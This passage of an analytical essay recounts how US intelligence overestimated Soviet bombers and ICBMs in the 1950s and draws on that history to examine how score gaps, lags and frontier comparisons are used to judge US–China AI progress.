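# The Cold War bomber and missile gaps as precedents for misjudging the US–China AI gap

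## What the bomber and missile gaps were, and the terms needed to discuss AI

The bomber gap and the missile gap were two mistaken American beliefs of the early Cold War. In each case, officials and politicians in Washington thought the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in a weapon that could carry nuclear bombs to American cities. Writers on artificial intelligence have since cited the missile gap as a warning about how Americans judge China's progress.

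The first of the two, the bomber gap, was the fear among American analysts in the mid-1950s that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in long-range jet bombers. They expected it to have many hundreds within a few years. It built about a hundred of its main model, the Bison, and the early ones lacked the range to attack most of the United States and fly home. Over the second half of the decade, photographs from American spy planes showed that the Soviet fleet was much smaller than expected.

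By then the worry had moved to missiles. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead from one superpower to the other and could not be stopped after launch. In October it put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. From then until 1961 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, far more ICBMs than the United States. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird) reprints a formerly secret CIA history that compares the forecasts with the true numbers. One official estimate had projected 140 to 200 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1961, but there were only four launchers, while the United States had several dozen ICBMs ready. Satellite photographs settled the question in the summer of 1961, with help from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying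 for the West.

President Eisenhower had already said in his last State of the Union address, in January 1961, that the bomber gap "was always a fiction" and that the missile gap showed "every sign of being the same". The quotes are from the text published by Weapons and Warfare, a military history site.

The missile gap was largely a forecast, and nobody had actually counted more Soviet missiles than American ones. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* describes it as a comparison between the missiles the United States then planned to have and those analysts thought the Soviet Union would have. It calls the Soviet forecast reasonable but wrong. That is a milder charge than threat inflation, which means presenting a rival as more dangerous than the available evidence supports. How much of the missile gap was honest error and how much was threat inflation is still disputed, and the answer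 affects what lessons we can fairly draw from it.

### Who estimated Soviet forces, and why it was hard

Several agencies produced the estimates, and they disagreed. The Army, Navy and Air Force each had an intelligence staff. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was younger, and for much of the 1950s government directives limited it to economic and scientific intelligence and left military matters to the services. The agencies combined their views in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), an agreed written judgment in which any agency could record its dissent in a footnote.

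This arrangement let the services estimate the threats on which their own budgets depended. In the 1960 NIE on Soviet long-range attack forces, the Army and Navy expected about 50 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, the Air Force expected about 200, and the CIA's figure fell between them. The Air Force, which would gain most from a large Soviet missile force, gave the highest estimate. Bird and Bird infer that self-interest influenced the figures. Both are retired CIA analysts and their account favors the agency, but the pattern is visible in the estimate itself. The low figures may not have been disinterested either, since the Army and Navy were competing with the Air Force for the same money. Even the lowest figure was more than ten times too high, so self-interest cannot be the whole explanation.

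Nobody had good evidence about Soviet weapons. Stalin had brought back severe security measures after the Second World War, and foreigners could not travel in most of the Soviet Union. Soviet citizens who talked to foreigners risked the attention of the secret police. Western agencies had no well-placed spy in the missile programme for most of the 1950s. The military historian Gresham writes that as late as 1956, most of what America and its allies knew about the country came from a handful of short flights across the border and from German wartime maps and photographs.

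Some information did get out. Émigrés could describe the early rocket work, though they knew little about current activity. An American radar in Turkey tracked missiles launched from one of the Soviet test ranges, and listening stations picked up telemetry, the radio signals a missile sends to its engineers during flight. Analysts learned about testing from these sources, but very little about how many missiles the factories were making or where the army was putting them, which was what Washington was arguing about. Soviet leaders made their own claims about production. In February 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted the claim.

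Two inventions allowed the United States to photograph the Soviet interior. The first was the U-2, a CIA aircraft that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach and began flying over the country in July 1956. Each flight covered only a strip of territory and broke international law. Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the missile controversy, partly in the hope of an arms agreement. In May 1960 Soviet forces shot one down, and the U-2 never flew over the country again. Corona, the first American photographic satellite programme, took over within months. After thirteen failures, its fourteenth attempt, in August 1960, brought back more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined.

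Coverage mattered so much because the analysts had to prove a negative. One good photograph can prove that a launch site exists, but proving that there are not two hundred of them requires photographs of every place where they might be. Until Corona supplied those, anyone who believed in a large Soviet force could claim it was in areas that had not been photographed, and Air Force officers did so. Bird and Bird think that hardly anyone at the time understood that this was the task.

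Poor evidence also led American intelligence to underestimate the Soviet Union. David (2020), a Smithsonian curator who used declassified papers to reconstruct the early history of missile intelligence, writes that the agencies missed practically every important Soviet breakthrough of the period, including the first ICBM tests and Sputnik. Soon afterward, the same agencies credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of missiles it did not have.

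### The vocabulary of AI comparisons

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts by training the model on data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given date, so last year's frontier model is usually an ordinary one now. Training and running these models takes compute, meaning computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres. Compute is probably the AI input most like a bomber factory, because it is physical and expensive, and outsiders can at least try to count it.

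Some developers keep their models' parameters secret and sell access over the internet, while others publish the parameters. A model with published parameters is called an open-weight model, and anyone with the hardware can run, test and alter it. Many writers call these models "open-source", somewhat loosely. Several leading Chinese developers have released open-weight models, so an American analyst can download and test a rival's product, which nobody at the CIA could do with Soviet weapons in 1958.

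Analysts usually test a model with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred mathematics problems or programming jobs. Because every model is given the same tasks, the scores are comparable, at least on those tasks. The American government has its own testers at CAISI, a centre within the standards institute NIST that examines American and Chinese models. The centre took a new name in autumn 2026.

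Outsiders can run tests of this kind only on models that developers let them use. The best of those models make up the released frontier, while the internal frontier consists of the best models developers hold, whether released or not. The internal frontier can be months ahead, and its lead may differ between the two countries. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a 2026 interview, the host asks how far the best models from Chinese laboratories, with GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 as the recent examples, are from the American frontier. The answer depends on which frontier one means, and outsiders can measure only the released one.

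Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The weaker model's developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This can be far cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that adversaries don't need to break into the Pentagon's systems when they can extract the logic of the public frontier models those systems are built on. If that is right, a follower's progress depends partly on what the leader chooses to release. The Soviet Union had no similar way to improve its missiles by using American ones.

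### Score gaps and lags

People who say China is "behind" may mean a score gap or a lag. A score gap is the difference between two models' results on the same scale on the same date. A lag is the time between one side reaching a level and the other reaching it.

Suppose the best American model scores 60 on a benchmark in January and its successor scores 75 in July. The first Chinese model to reach 60 also does so in July. The score gap that month is 15 points. The lag is six months, the time between the American and Chinese models reaching 60.

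Over the next year or so in this example, American models reach 90 in January and 94 by September, with progress slow because few unsolved tasks remain. A Chinese model reaches 90 that September. The score gap has fallen from 15 points to 4, but the lag has grown from six months to eight. A newspaper could truthfully report from the same test scores that China is catching up or that it is falling further behind.

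If the leader improves at a steady rate, the lag is roughly the score gap divided by that rate. A ten-point gap is a lag of five months if the leader gains two points a month, and twenty months if it gains half a point a month. Converting a score gap into time therefore requires knowing how fast the leader was improving over that part of the scale.

### How large, which way, and does it matter?

A lag or a score gap measures the size of a difference. People tend to confuse that size with whether the difference is growing or shrinking, and with whether it matters.

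All of them came up over missiles. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM first, which gave it a real but small lead. Within about two years the United States had overtaken it. Bird and Bird think the balance of deployed missiles favoured the Americans by 1961 and probably as early as 1959. So for part of the period of greatest alarm, the American public was wrong about who was ahead as well as by how much. It is harder to say whether the imagined lead would have mattered. Those who feared it most thought it would let the Soviet Union blackmail the West or destroy American forces in a surprise attack. The agencies took a calmer view in their early 1960 NIE on Soviet policy. They judged that cost and risk would keep the Soviet Union from building a force strong enough to win a general war without unacceptable losses, though this was compatible with expecting it to build hundreds of missiles.

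The same confusion turns up in writing about AI. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* makes a claim about direction, that the American lead in frontier models, once supposed to be more than a year, has shrunk. *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, from the same outlet, makes a claim about size, that open Chinese models lag by about three to seven months, depending on who is estimating. It then dismisses that lead as militarily meaningless, arguing that the contest will go to whichever armed forces put AI to use fastest. A reader could accept the figure and reject the dismissal, or the reverse. Benchmark evidence bears on the size of the lead but hardly on its military importance.

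*Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023), by Christopher Mouton, an engineer at the research institute RAND, is mainly about which gaps matter. The title comes from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which an American general worries during a nuclear war that the Soviets will have better mine shafts to shelter in. Mouton listed an "artificial intelligence gap" among half a dozen current American anxieties about China, alongside hypersonic missiles and cobalt. He objected to treating every shortfall as a threat to national survival without first working out which ones have consequences for security, though he did not call any of them laughable.

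### How the missile gap entered the debate about AI

Before Mouton, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl connected the missile gap to what they called the frothier warnings in Washington about an "AI gap" with China, in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). They relied on the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear planner who had believed in the Soviet lead and later learned that the United States had been ahead by about ten to one. They also cited the AI researcher Missy Cummings's point that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily, and that a rival may then spend heavily to match something that does not exist. Khrushchev's boasts about mass production seem to be a similar case from the missile gap.

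Belfield and Ruhl recommended vigorous intelligence gathering and a sober reading of the results, not complacency. They thought the United States was comfortably ahead because of the strong position it and its allies held in the chip supply chain, influential research and talent. These advantages were reasonable to cite in July 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared, but they are inputs to AI and do not show how American and Chinese models compared even then.

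By 2026 the comparison had become part of a policy argument. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, disputes the claim that China will win the race if the United States paces its AI development, calling it a misreading of what Beijing can do. The stakes are higher in this version because, if fear of China is the main reason for not slowing down, misjudging China's position also means misjudging how cautious the United States can be.

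Not everyone who knows the history draws Vagle's lesson from it, and there are three main views. The first is that alarm about Chinese AI repeats the missile gap, with interested parties again assuming the worst where evidence is short. The second is that underestimating a rival is the greater danger, as it was when American intelligence failed to anticipate the first Soviet ICBM and Sputnik. The third is that missile counts are a poor guide to AI. Cameras can find a launcher, but a model's ability is a matter of degree and changes from month to month, and the model itself may be unreleased and held on a company's own computers.

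## How the bomber gap was estimated and disproved

In 1953 an American military attaché saw a large new bomber at Ramenskoye airfield, south of Moscow. The Soviet air force showed it publicly at the 1954 May Day parade, and NATO gave it the codename Bison. It had four jet engines and looked equivalent to the B-52, the American intercontinental bomber then just entering production. Until then the best-known Soviet long-range bomber had been a copy of the American B-29 from the Second World War, so a modern design of this size surprised American analysts.

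In 1954 the agencies expected about 100 Soviet jet heavy bombers by mid-1959, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, an official history of the Soviet estimates. This modest first forecast was close to the number of Bisons eventually built, and much better than the forecasts of the next three years, when the agencies had more evidence.

### The flypast of 1955

In July 1955 the Soviet air force held its Aviation Day display at Tushino airfield in Moscow. Ten Bison bombers flew past the reviewing stand, and what seem to have been the same ten then circled back out of sight and flew past again in a different formation. Western observers thought they had seen at least 20. Some of an air force's aircraft are always under repair, so analysts applied the usual rates and estimated that 20 in the air meant up to 40 in existence. According to the CIA history, the ten were probably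 all the Bisons that existed.

Accounts of the display differ. In some, observers counted 28 aircraft, and the CIA history refers to Bisons appearing in numbers at a May Day display that year as well as on Aviation Day. Aviation Day cannot have been the only cause of the alarm, which had certainly begun by the spring. By then the Air Force had already announced faster B-52 production, after what Time called weeks of conflicting reports on the two air forces.

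It is also unclear how far Moscow meant to mislead anyone. The American agencies examined this in a 1957 special NIE, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception*. They thought it unlikely that a hoax had inflated their July 1956 bomber figures, mainly because the Soviet Union had passed up easy ways to raise them further. The agencies had recently cut their figures because of new evidence, much of which Moscow could have withheld or altered.

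The effect of the flypast should have worn off quickly, because on 26 April 1956 competent observers saw 22 Bisons in the air at once, together with 12 Bears, a propeller-driven heavy bomber. Analysts now had a real, though small, force to count. Miscounting ten aircraft as 20 could make the estimate for 1955 wrong by a few dozen. Analysts had to make assumptions about the future to reach many hundreds.

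### From forty Bisons to five hundred

The CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956), an NIE from that March, estimated that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears in service in January 1956 and would have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. The agencies wrote that they lacked the intelligence to estimate the planned size of the force "with a confidence that satisfies us", so they relied heavily on what Soviet factories could build and what Soviet leaders would need.

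The forecast implied that Soviet factories would have built about 700 Bisons by mid-1959, or about sixteen a month. Nobody had seen production near that rate, but analysts expected it to climb because aircraft factories usually start slowly and speed up as workers learn the job. The CIA's *Quarterly Estimate of the Production of Aircraft in the Sino-Soviet Bloc* (1956) explains that the agency's economists had begun to model Soviet plants on the American aircraft industry's postwar record. This method is sensible if the other side is trying, as American firms were, to build a great many bombers as fast as possible.

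The forecast also depended on more factory space, as the agencies acknowledged when they updated it in another special NIE, the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the Continental US in Mid-1960* (1957). They now expected 500 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1960, and thought Soviet industry could build them if it devoted a larger share of its plants to heavy bombers. It never did so for the Bison, which was built only at the Fili plant in Moscow, according to a later comparison of the Bison and the B-52 by the CIA (1965).

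The argument about Soviet needs was a chain of deductions. Soviet leaders would think it essential to strengthen their ability to attack the United States. Long-range missiles would not be ready in time, so the leaders would have to rely on aircraft and would make a substantial effort to build heavy bombers. Each step is plausible only if Moscow saw the problem as an American air planner would have. According to the CIA history, analysts also expected Soviet designers to follow the American sequence, moving in an orderly way from their copy of the B-29, through something like the B-36, to something like the B-52.

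Assuming a force of 500 Bisons required the analysts to make further assumptions. In January 1957 they calculated that such a force would need about 350 tankers to refuel it in flight, though they knew of no Soviet tanker in production or in service. They doubted that Moscow would build that many by 1960, and suggested that it could build about 150 without disrupting the bomber programme.

There was evidence at the time that the Soviet Union was building most of its bombers for use closer to home. By the economists' count, Soviet factories had built about 640 Badgers by the middle of 1956, against 56 Bisons. The Badger, a medium jet bomber, was well suited to a war in Europe or Asia but could reach most American targets only on a one-way mission. The Soviet Union never regarded the Bison as satisfactory, according to the CIA history, and by the late 1950s had decided to concentrate on missiles.

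### The Symington hearings

These estimates were secret, but the argument about them was becoming public. Early in 1956, General Nathan Twining, the Air Force Chief of Staff, told senators on the Armed Services Committee that Soviet Bisons already outnumbered American B-52s. He expected the Soviet Union to stay ahead for some time if production went as predicted.

The committee's chairman, Richard Russell, appointed a subcommittee under Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat who had been the first Secretary of the Air Force. It was to determine whether the Air Force had the policies, legal authority and money to do its job, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Symington Subcommittee's Airpower Findings* (1957). Hearings opened on 16 April 1956. The Republican members soon had the inquiry widened to cover naval and Marine aircraft, which competed with the Air Force for the same budget.

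In July, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, had testified between 25 April and 2 May. The hearings gave the Air Force's forecasts a national audience, though secrecy limited what anyone could say about the evidence behind them. Time described officials in Washington rushing to protect secrets when LeMay appeared.

Witnesses contradicted one another, and the senators disagreed about what that meant. *Twining Due for New Questioning*, a newspaper report of the time, said that Symington planned more hearings to sort out the conflicts. Leverett Saltonstall, a Republican, objected that they were mostly differences of opinion rather than fact. Senator Henry Jackson, who supported Symington, said that nobody disputed that America then led in quality. He thought the argument was about what the country had to do to stay ahead in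 1958 to 1960. Saltonstall had a point, because a forecast for 1960 could not be a matter of fact in 1956, but Twining had also made a claim about the present, which could be checked.

### The factory figures and the U-2

The CIA's economists were already checking the bomber estimate. Their quarterly estimate appeared on 20 July 1956, but they had settled its conclusions by 25 June, before any U-2 had flown over the Soviet Union. They estimated that the Soviet Union had built six Bears and no more than 27 Bisons by the end of 1955. The March NIE had estimated that 40 Bisons and 35 Bears were in service on 1 January 1956. If the economists were right, its figures for both types were higher than the number built.

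The same document lists 34 heavy bombers delivered to American forces in 1955 alone. Based on those figures, Twining's claim was probably wrong when he made it.

The economists thought that another 29 Bisons had followed in the first half of 1956, for a total of 56. After late evidence arrived, they added a note that the half-year's output was probably under ten, or fewer than two a month, and the total about 35. The March forecast required about sixteen a month. They supported their lower count for 1955 by citing the small number of Bisons that observers had seen at the Moscow plant. Censors have removed other passages, and it is not clear whether the late evidence included anything from the U-2.

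Accounts of the bomber gap often credit these economists with working out production from the serial numbers on the aircraft. If a factory numbers its aircraft in sequence from one, the highest number seen is a minimum for total output, and the spread of the other numbers indicates roughly how many lie beyond it. Suppose observers read five numbers at random and the highest is 25. The standard estimate adds a fifth of 25 and subtracts one, giving 29. The method fails if the factory skips numbers or starts somewhere other than one. The declassified text of the July 1956 estimate does not mention serial numbers, so their role in this correction is uncertain.

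U-2 aircraft made five flights over the Soviet Union between 4 and 10 July 1956, and finding Bisons was one of their main purposes. The first, to Leningrad, passed over several military airfields. The second photographed the Fili plant and the airfield at Ramenskoye where crews tested the new bombers. According to the CIA's own history of the programme, in a section that the C&E Museum reprints as *The End of the Bomber Gap*, the Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bisons, but the flights found none at any of the nine long-range bomber bases they photographed.

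A widely repeated account, in which the U-2 at first made the error worse, fits neither the CIA's history nor the estimates. It says that the pilot Martin Knutson photographed 30 Bisons at one airfield on 9 July, and that analysts multiplied them by the number of Soviet bomber bases without realising that he had found the whole fleet. The agencies then knew of about 25 home bases, so multiplying would have given them some 750 Bisons in service. They actually estimated about 40 in January 1956 and still 40 in October. The forecast of several hundred dates from March, before the first flight. It rose from 400 to 500 by the following January, but the 500 was for a date one year later. Knutson may well have seen a row of Bisons somewhere, perhaps at a field that received new aircraft from the factory. If so, 30 is close to the total the economists had already reached.

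The empty bases were weaker proof than the CIA's history implies. The nine bases were only about a third of those the agencies knew of, and the aircraft that observers had seen over Moscow in April had to be somewhere. The Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* rightly cautions that the absence of aircraft at these bases did not by itself settle the question of production. The photographs were persuasive because they agreed with the factory figures, which were based on separate evidence.

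### How the forecast came down

The correction took about two years. In November 1956 the CIA began to give out lower figures for Soviet bomber production, based on U-2 photographs, but could not reveal their source. Some members of Congress suggested that someone had inflated the old figures to get the Air Force more money, or that the White House had ordered the new ones reduced to save money. Secrecy also hindered work inside the CIA, where many analysts had no access to the photographs and nobody could use them in the agency's publications.

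In January 1957, six months after the flights, the agencies had the current number of Soviet heavy bombers about right but still forecast 800 for mid-1960. Secrecy does not fully explain the high forecast. It had never depended much on the current number, so correcting that number made little difference. The agencies still believed that Moscow needed the bombers and could build them.

Army intelligence pointed out in a footnote that going from 40 Bisons to 500 would take more than ten new aircraft a month, and the factory had been building two or three a month for some time. The Army wanted a range of 180 to 500, with the lower end assuming only that production would continue at its current rate. Its arithmetic was sound, though it had its own reasons to prefer a low figure.

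By spring the shortfall was hard to ignore. In the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957), the board that drafted the NIEs found that the Soviet programme had "again lagged behind our estimates" and that this called the figure of 800 into question. It still advised against publishing an immediate correction because the evidence was incomplete and there were inconclusive signs that Bison production was at last rising. The subject was also contentious enough that the board preferred to wait for the next full estimate.

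The table compares the forecasts with what the agencies or later historians found.

| Forecast made | For | Bisons | Bears | Later finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | mid-1959 | about 100 jet heavy bombers | – | fewer than 100 Bisons ever built |
| March 1956 | mid-1959 | 400 | 300 | fewer than 100 Bisons ever built; about 100 Bears kept in service |
| 1956 | mid-1957 | about 90 | about 130 | 35–45 Bisons and 30–40 Bears in service in May 1957 |
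| January 1957 | mid-1960 | 500 | 300 | as for March 1956 |

In the deception study, finished twelve days after the board's memorandum, the agencies wrote that analysts accept most new information because it fits a picture they have already formed. The more elaborate the picture, the more rigid it becomes, and analysts tend to reject anything startling, at least for a while. The agencies were writing about estimates in general, but the bomber forecast is a good example, and this habit may explain some of the delay.

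Defense Secretary Charles Wilson said publicly that American intelligence had overrated Soviet production, and he slowed the B-52 programme, as Time's *Defense Airplane Slowdown* reported. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, by the president's son and aide, later described a "continuing downward trend" in the annual estimates. In 1957 the intelligence agencies acknowledged that production of both bombers had fallen short, and in 1958 they concluded that the Soviet Union had probably given up the idea of a rapid build-up with its existing models. Some in the Air Force still disagreed, and in May 1958 the service was suggesting that bombers might be coming from plants in three other cities that no U-2 had photographed.

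## How the missile gap was estimated and disproved

American intelligence had even less evidence about Soviet missiles than about Soviet bombers. *Validity Study of NIE 11-6-54* (March 1957), in which analysts reviewed their first NIE on Soviet guided missiles, from 1954, described the firm evidence as still "extremely meager" and noted that agreement between the old estimate and the new one did not show that either was right. In a 1955 update, *NIE 11-12-55*, the agencies had explained that they derived their figures for several types of missile mainly from what they thought the Soviet Union needed and from American experience, as they also did in the bomber forecasts.

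### Sputnik and the figure of 500

The Soviet Union probably made its first two ICBM test flights on 21 August and 7 September 1957, according to *Evaluation of Evidence Concerning Soviet ICBM Flight Tests*, a special National Intelligence Estimate issued that September. The same type of rocket launched Sputnik four weeks after the second test. Ryan and Keeley, in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, call Sputnik a psychological shock to the American public.

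The tests and the satellite also led the agencies to expect Soviet ICBMs sooner. They had estimated that the first ones would be ready for use in 1960 or 1961, but in December they changed this to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957).

The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program*, a special National Intelligence Estimate dated 10 December 1957, projected that the Soviet Union would begin with up to 10 prototype missiles. It could have 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten, which meant between mid-1960 and mid-1962. The agencies gave these as rates at which missiles "could probably be produced". They thought the programme might already be on a "crash" basis, with Soviet leaders putting it ahead of almost everything else.

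The agencies chose 500 ICBMs as an arbitrary definition of a "substantial" force. The August 1958 NIE *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, repeated the figure and stated that the Soviet Union could now reach it in 1961, or in 1962 at the latest. In a footnote, the agencies explained that they had picked the figures to give some measure of Soviet capacity, not to estimate what Moscow would want or stockpile. They also acknowledged that they had no direct evidence of preparations to produce or deploy ICBMs. Without the footnote, the figure looked like a forecast, and many people took it for one.

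The journalist Fred Kaplan gives a less innocent explanation of the number in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint. He writes that Air Force Intelligence had expected about 500 long-range bombers, and when these failed to appear it changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the figure. The dates fit his account, since the agencies forecast 500 Bisons for mid-1960 in January 1957 and were writing about 500 missiles for roughly the same period eleven months later. But 500 is the kind of round number people choose when they have nothing to count, so the match proves little. Kaplan is more convincing when he argues that nearly everyone in the agencies believed Moscow wanted a large force to attack the United States, and that after Sputnik they could drop the bomber forecast and keep that belief.

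The table compares the main estimates with the number of launchers that analysts established later in the 1960s. The first two estimates cover missiles held by trained units. From February 1960, the agencies counted missiles on launchers, excluding spares.

| Estimate | Main forecast | Dissents | True number of launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | none on the numbers | 4 in mid-1960, 38 in mid-1962 |
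| August 1958 | 100 in 1960; 500 in 1961 or 1962 | none on the numbers | 4 in mid-1960 and mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 |
| February 1960 (the 1959 NIE) | 140–200 in mid-1961; 350–450 in mid-1963 | Army and Navy about 140 in mid-1961; Air Force 185, then 640 in mid-1963 | 4, then 91 |
| August 1960 | CIA director: 150 in mid-1961, 400 in mid-1963 | Army and Navy 50, then 200; Air Force 200, then 700 | 4, then 91 |
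| June 1961 | 50–100 in mid-1961; 150–300 in mid-1963 | Army and Navy "a few", then 100–200; State Department 75–125, then 200–450; Air Force at least 120, then 550 | 4, then 91 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 at the time; 75–125 in mid-1963 | Air Force about 50 in mid-1961, then 250 | about 4, then 91 |

### The missing test flights

The first serious doubts about the missile gap came from counting Soviet missile tests. CIA scientists tracked the flights with radar and other sensors, and by the summer of 1958 they had counted only six ICBM firings, with none for some time. Colonel Thomas Lanphier thought this count was far too low. He had been Symington's assistant at the Air Force and now worked for Convair, which made Atlas, the first American ICBM. He told Symington that CIA staff were misleading their own director, Allen Dulles, and in August the two men went to see Dulles. An interagency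 committee spent a couple of weeks looking for the extra tests and found none. Its best guess was that Lanphier's sources had counted shorter-range missiles as ICBMs.

Lanphier had a commercial interest in a large Soviet programme, but he had also noticed a real inconsistency. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty test flights before anyone could rely on it, and building the launch sites took longer still. A country that was going to have 100 ICBMs ready by 1960 should have fired many more than six by August 1958. Lanphier thought the count of test flights was wrong. Over the following months, Dulles and his staff reluctantly decided that the forecast was wrong instead, though they had no other forecast to replace it.

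Symington took the complaint to Eisenhower at the end of August, without success. When talk of a missile gap began to spread that year, Eisenhower had asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had become of the bomber gap. Goodpaster went through the old NIEs and reported that they had assumed a second Bison factory and production rates that turned out to be false. So Eisenhower was already using the first gap as a precedent for judging the second. He was right to doubt the forecast, although he could not learn from the precedent how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

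In August 1959, with Soviet ICBM tests still below expectations, Dulles called in a panel of outside experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. The previous November the panel had expected a total of 30 to 40 tests by July 1959, but there had been 25. It concluded that the programme was "deliberate", not the crash programme the agencies had earlier suspected. It foresaw only 10 missiles deployed in the near term, but thought the Soviet Union might have 400 to 500 by late 1962, so its correction made the forecast less urgent without greatly reducing the number of missiles expected.

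### From what Moscow could do to what it would do

The agencies now tried to estimate what Soviet leaders intended to build. The result was the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, an NIE numbered for 1959 but approved in February 1960. The agencies calculated that Moscow would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 to be very confident of severely damaging American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. Only a crash programme could supply that many in time, and they saw no sign of one. Even with that many missiles, the Soviet Union would have to expect retaliation from bombers in the air and from ships and submarines. The agencies estimated that Soviet leaders would settle for a smaller force of 140 to 200 missiles, large enough to deter an attack or to strike first if they thought one was coming.

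This was better reasoning than in 1957, but the figure was still 35 to 50 times too high, partly because the agencies still relied on factory capacity. According to Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter's secret CIA history in Bird and Bird, the low end of the range was the output of one missile plant and the high end was the output of two.

An annex to the CIA's NIE of June 1961, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), gives the method in more detail. Analysts imagined one large factory that started work in early 1959, took eighteen months to reach full speed, and then made 10 to 15 missiles a month. If its output rose evenly, it would have built 90 to 135 missiles by mid-1960 and another 120 to 180 over the following year. That gives a total of 210 to 315, close to the agencies' estimate of "some 200 to 300". But the analysts did not know which factory was building the missiles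 or how fast it was working. They had narrowed it down to a few large plants, probably in Kuybyshev.

Air Force Intelligence, by contrast, thought the February 1960 estimate was too low. Its chief thought Soviet leaders would not be content with deterrence but wanted "decisive military superiority" and would accept the expense. This implied 640 missiles on launchers by mid-1963 and 880 a year later. Photographs of launch sites could not directly settle the disagreement because it was about what Soviet leaders wanted.

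The change of method was also hard to defend in public. In 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because the agencies were now judging what Moscow intended to do rather than what it could do. To the administration's critics, the method seemed to have been changed to get a more favorable estimate. Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing on 29 January by asking why "the yardstick" had changed. Dulles answered that the main change was better evidence, and he faced hostile questioning until the evening.

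Dulles left angry and ordered another search through the evidence. The dispute concerned a long list of suspected launch sites that the Air Force had at first kept from the other agencies. By September 1960 a working group had evaluated about 95 locations. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam, in Soviet Central Asia. It found no probable sites and four possible ones, left twelve undetermined, and rated the rest doubtful or worse.

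CIA analysts also asked American missile contractors what it took to deploy 500 ICBMs. They calculated from the answers that the Soviet Union would have needed many factories and up to 500,000 construction workers. Probably no country could have hidden an effort on that scale. The Air Force replied that the United States was failing to collect the evidence, and intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, claimed in briefings that the missiles were in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

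The agencies disagreed most in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the NIE of August 1960. They wrote that they could not identify any operational launch sites or training of missile troops. They gave up on a single forecast and drew up three "illustrative" programmes, A, B and C. Dulles, for the CIA, chose A, the Air Force chose B, and the Army and Navy chose C. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a CIA memorandum from May 1961, gives the programmes' mid-1961 figures as 150, 200 and 50 missiles respectively. The United States then planned to have 65 Atlas missiles in 1961, so the Soviet Union would be more than two to one ahead by the CIA's figure and slightly behind by the Army and Navy's.

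Army intelligence argued in a footnote to the document that the other agencies were treating the lack of direct evidence as a reason to fall back on theory. The Army thought that much of the available evidence was negative, and that ignoring this negative evidence led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

### Why the R-7 stayed at the test range

All of these forecasts assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy the missile it was testing, the R-7, which American analysts called the SS-6. That was a natural assumption, because about 80 percent of the R-7 flights that left the ground between mid-1957 and mid-1960 succeeded. Parkinson and Potter call the continued testing the strongest evidence the agencies had, but it misled them.

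The R-7 worked well as a rocket but was impractical as a weapon. The agencies estimated in 1961 that it was twice as bulky as Atlas. It probably had to travel by rail, and crews had to finish assembling it in permanent buildings at the launch site, then raise it with heavy equipment. Its propellants could not be stored in the missile, so each missile needed on-site storage for the equivalent of at least five large rail tank cars of fuel and oxidiser, which crews pumped aboard before launch. Preparing it could take most of a day. It also needed guidance equipment on the ground nearby, and such a site was hard to protect against attack. A force of 150 would have been enormously expensive and an easy target for bombers.

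Soviet designers were working on a smaller missile, the SS-7, with fuel that crews could leave in the tanks. In September 1961 the agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had probably chosen in about 1958 to build only a few R-7s as weapons and wait for its successor. If so, they made that choice just as American forecasts were at their highest. The R-7 continued to launch spacecraft, and each success made Soviet missiles look more formidable.

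In June 1961 the agencies set out three accounts of the same launches and construction work, and the evidence from the test range could not show which was right. In one, the Soviet Union had deployed hardly any missiles before 1961, and in the other two it had been deploying them since early 1960.

### How the belief spread

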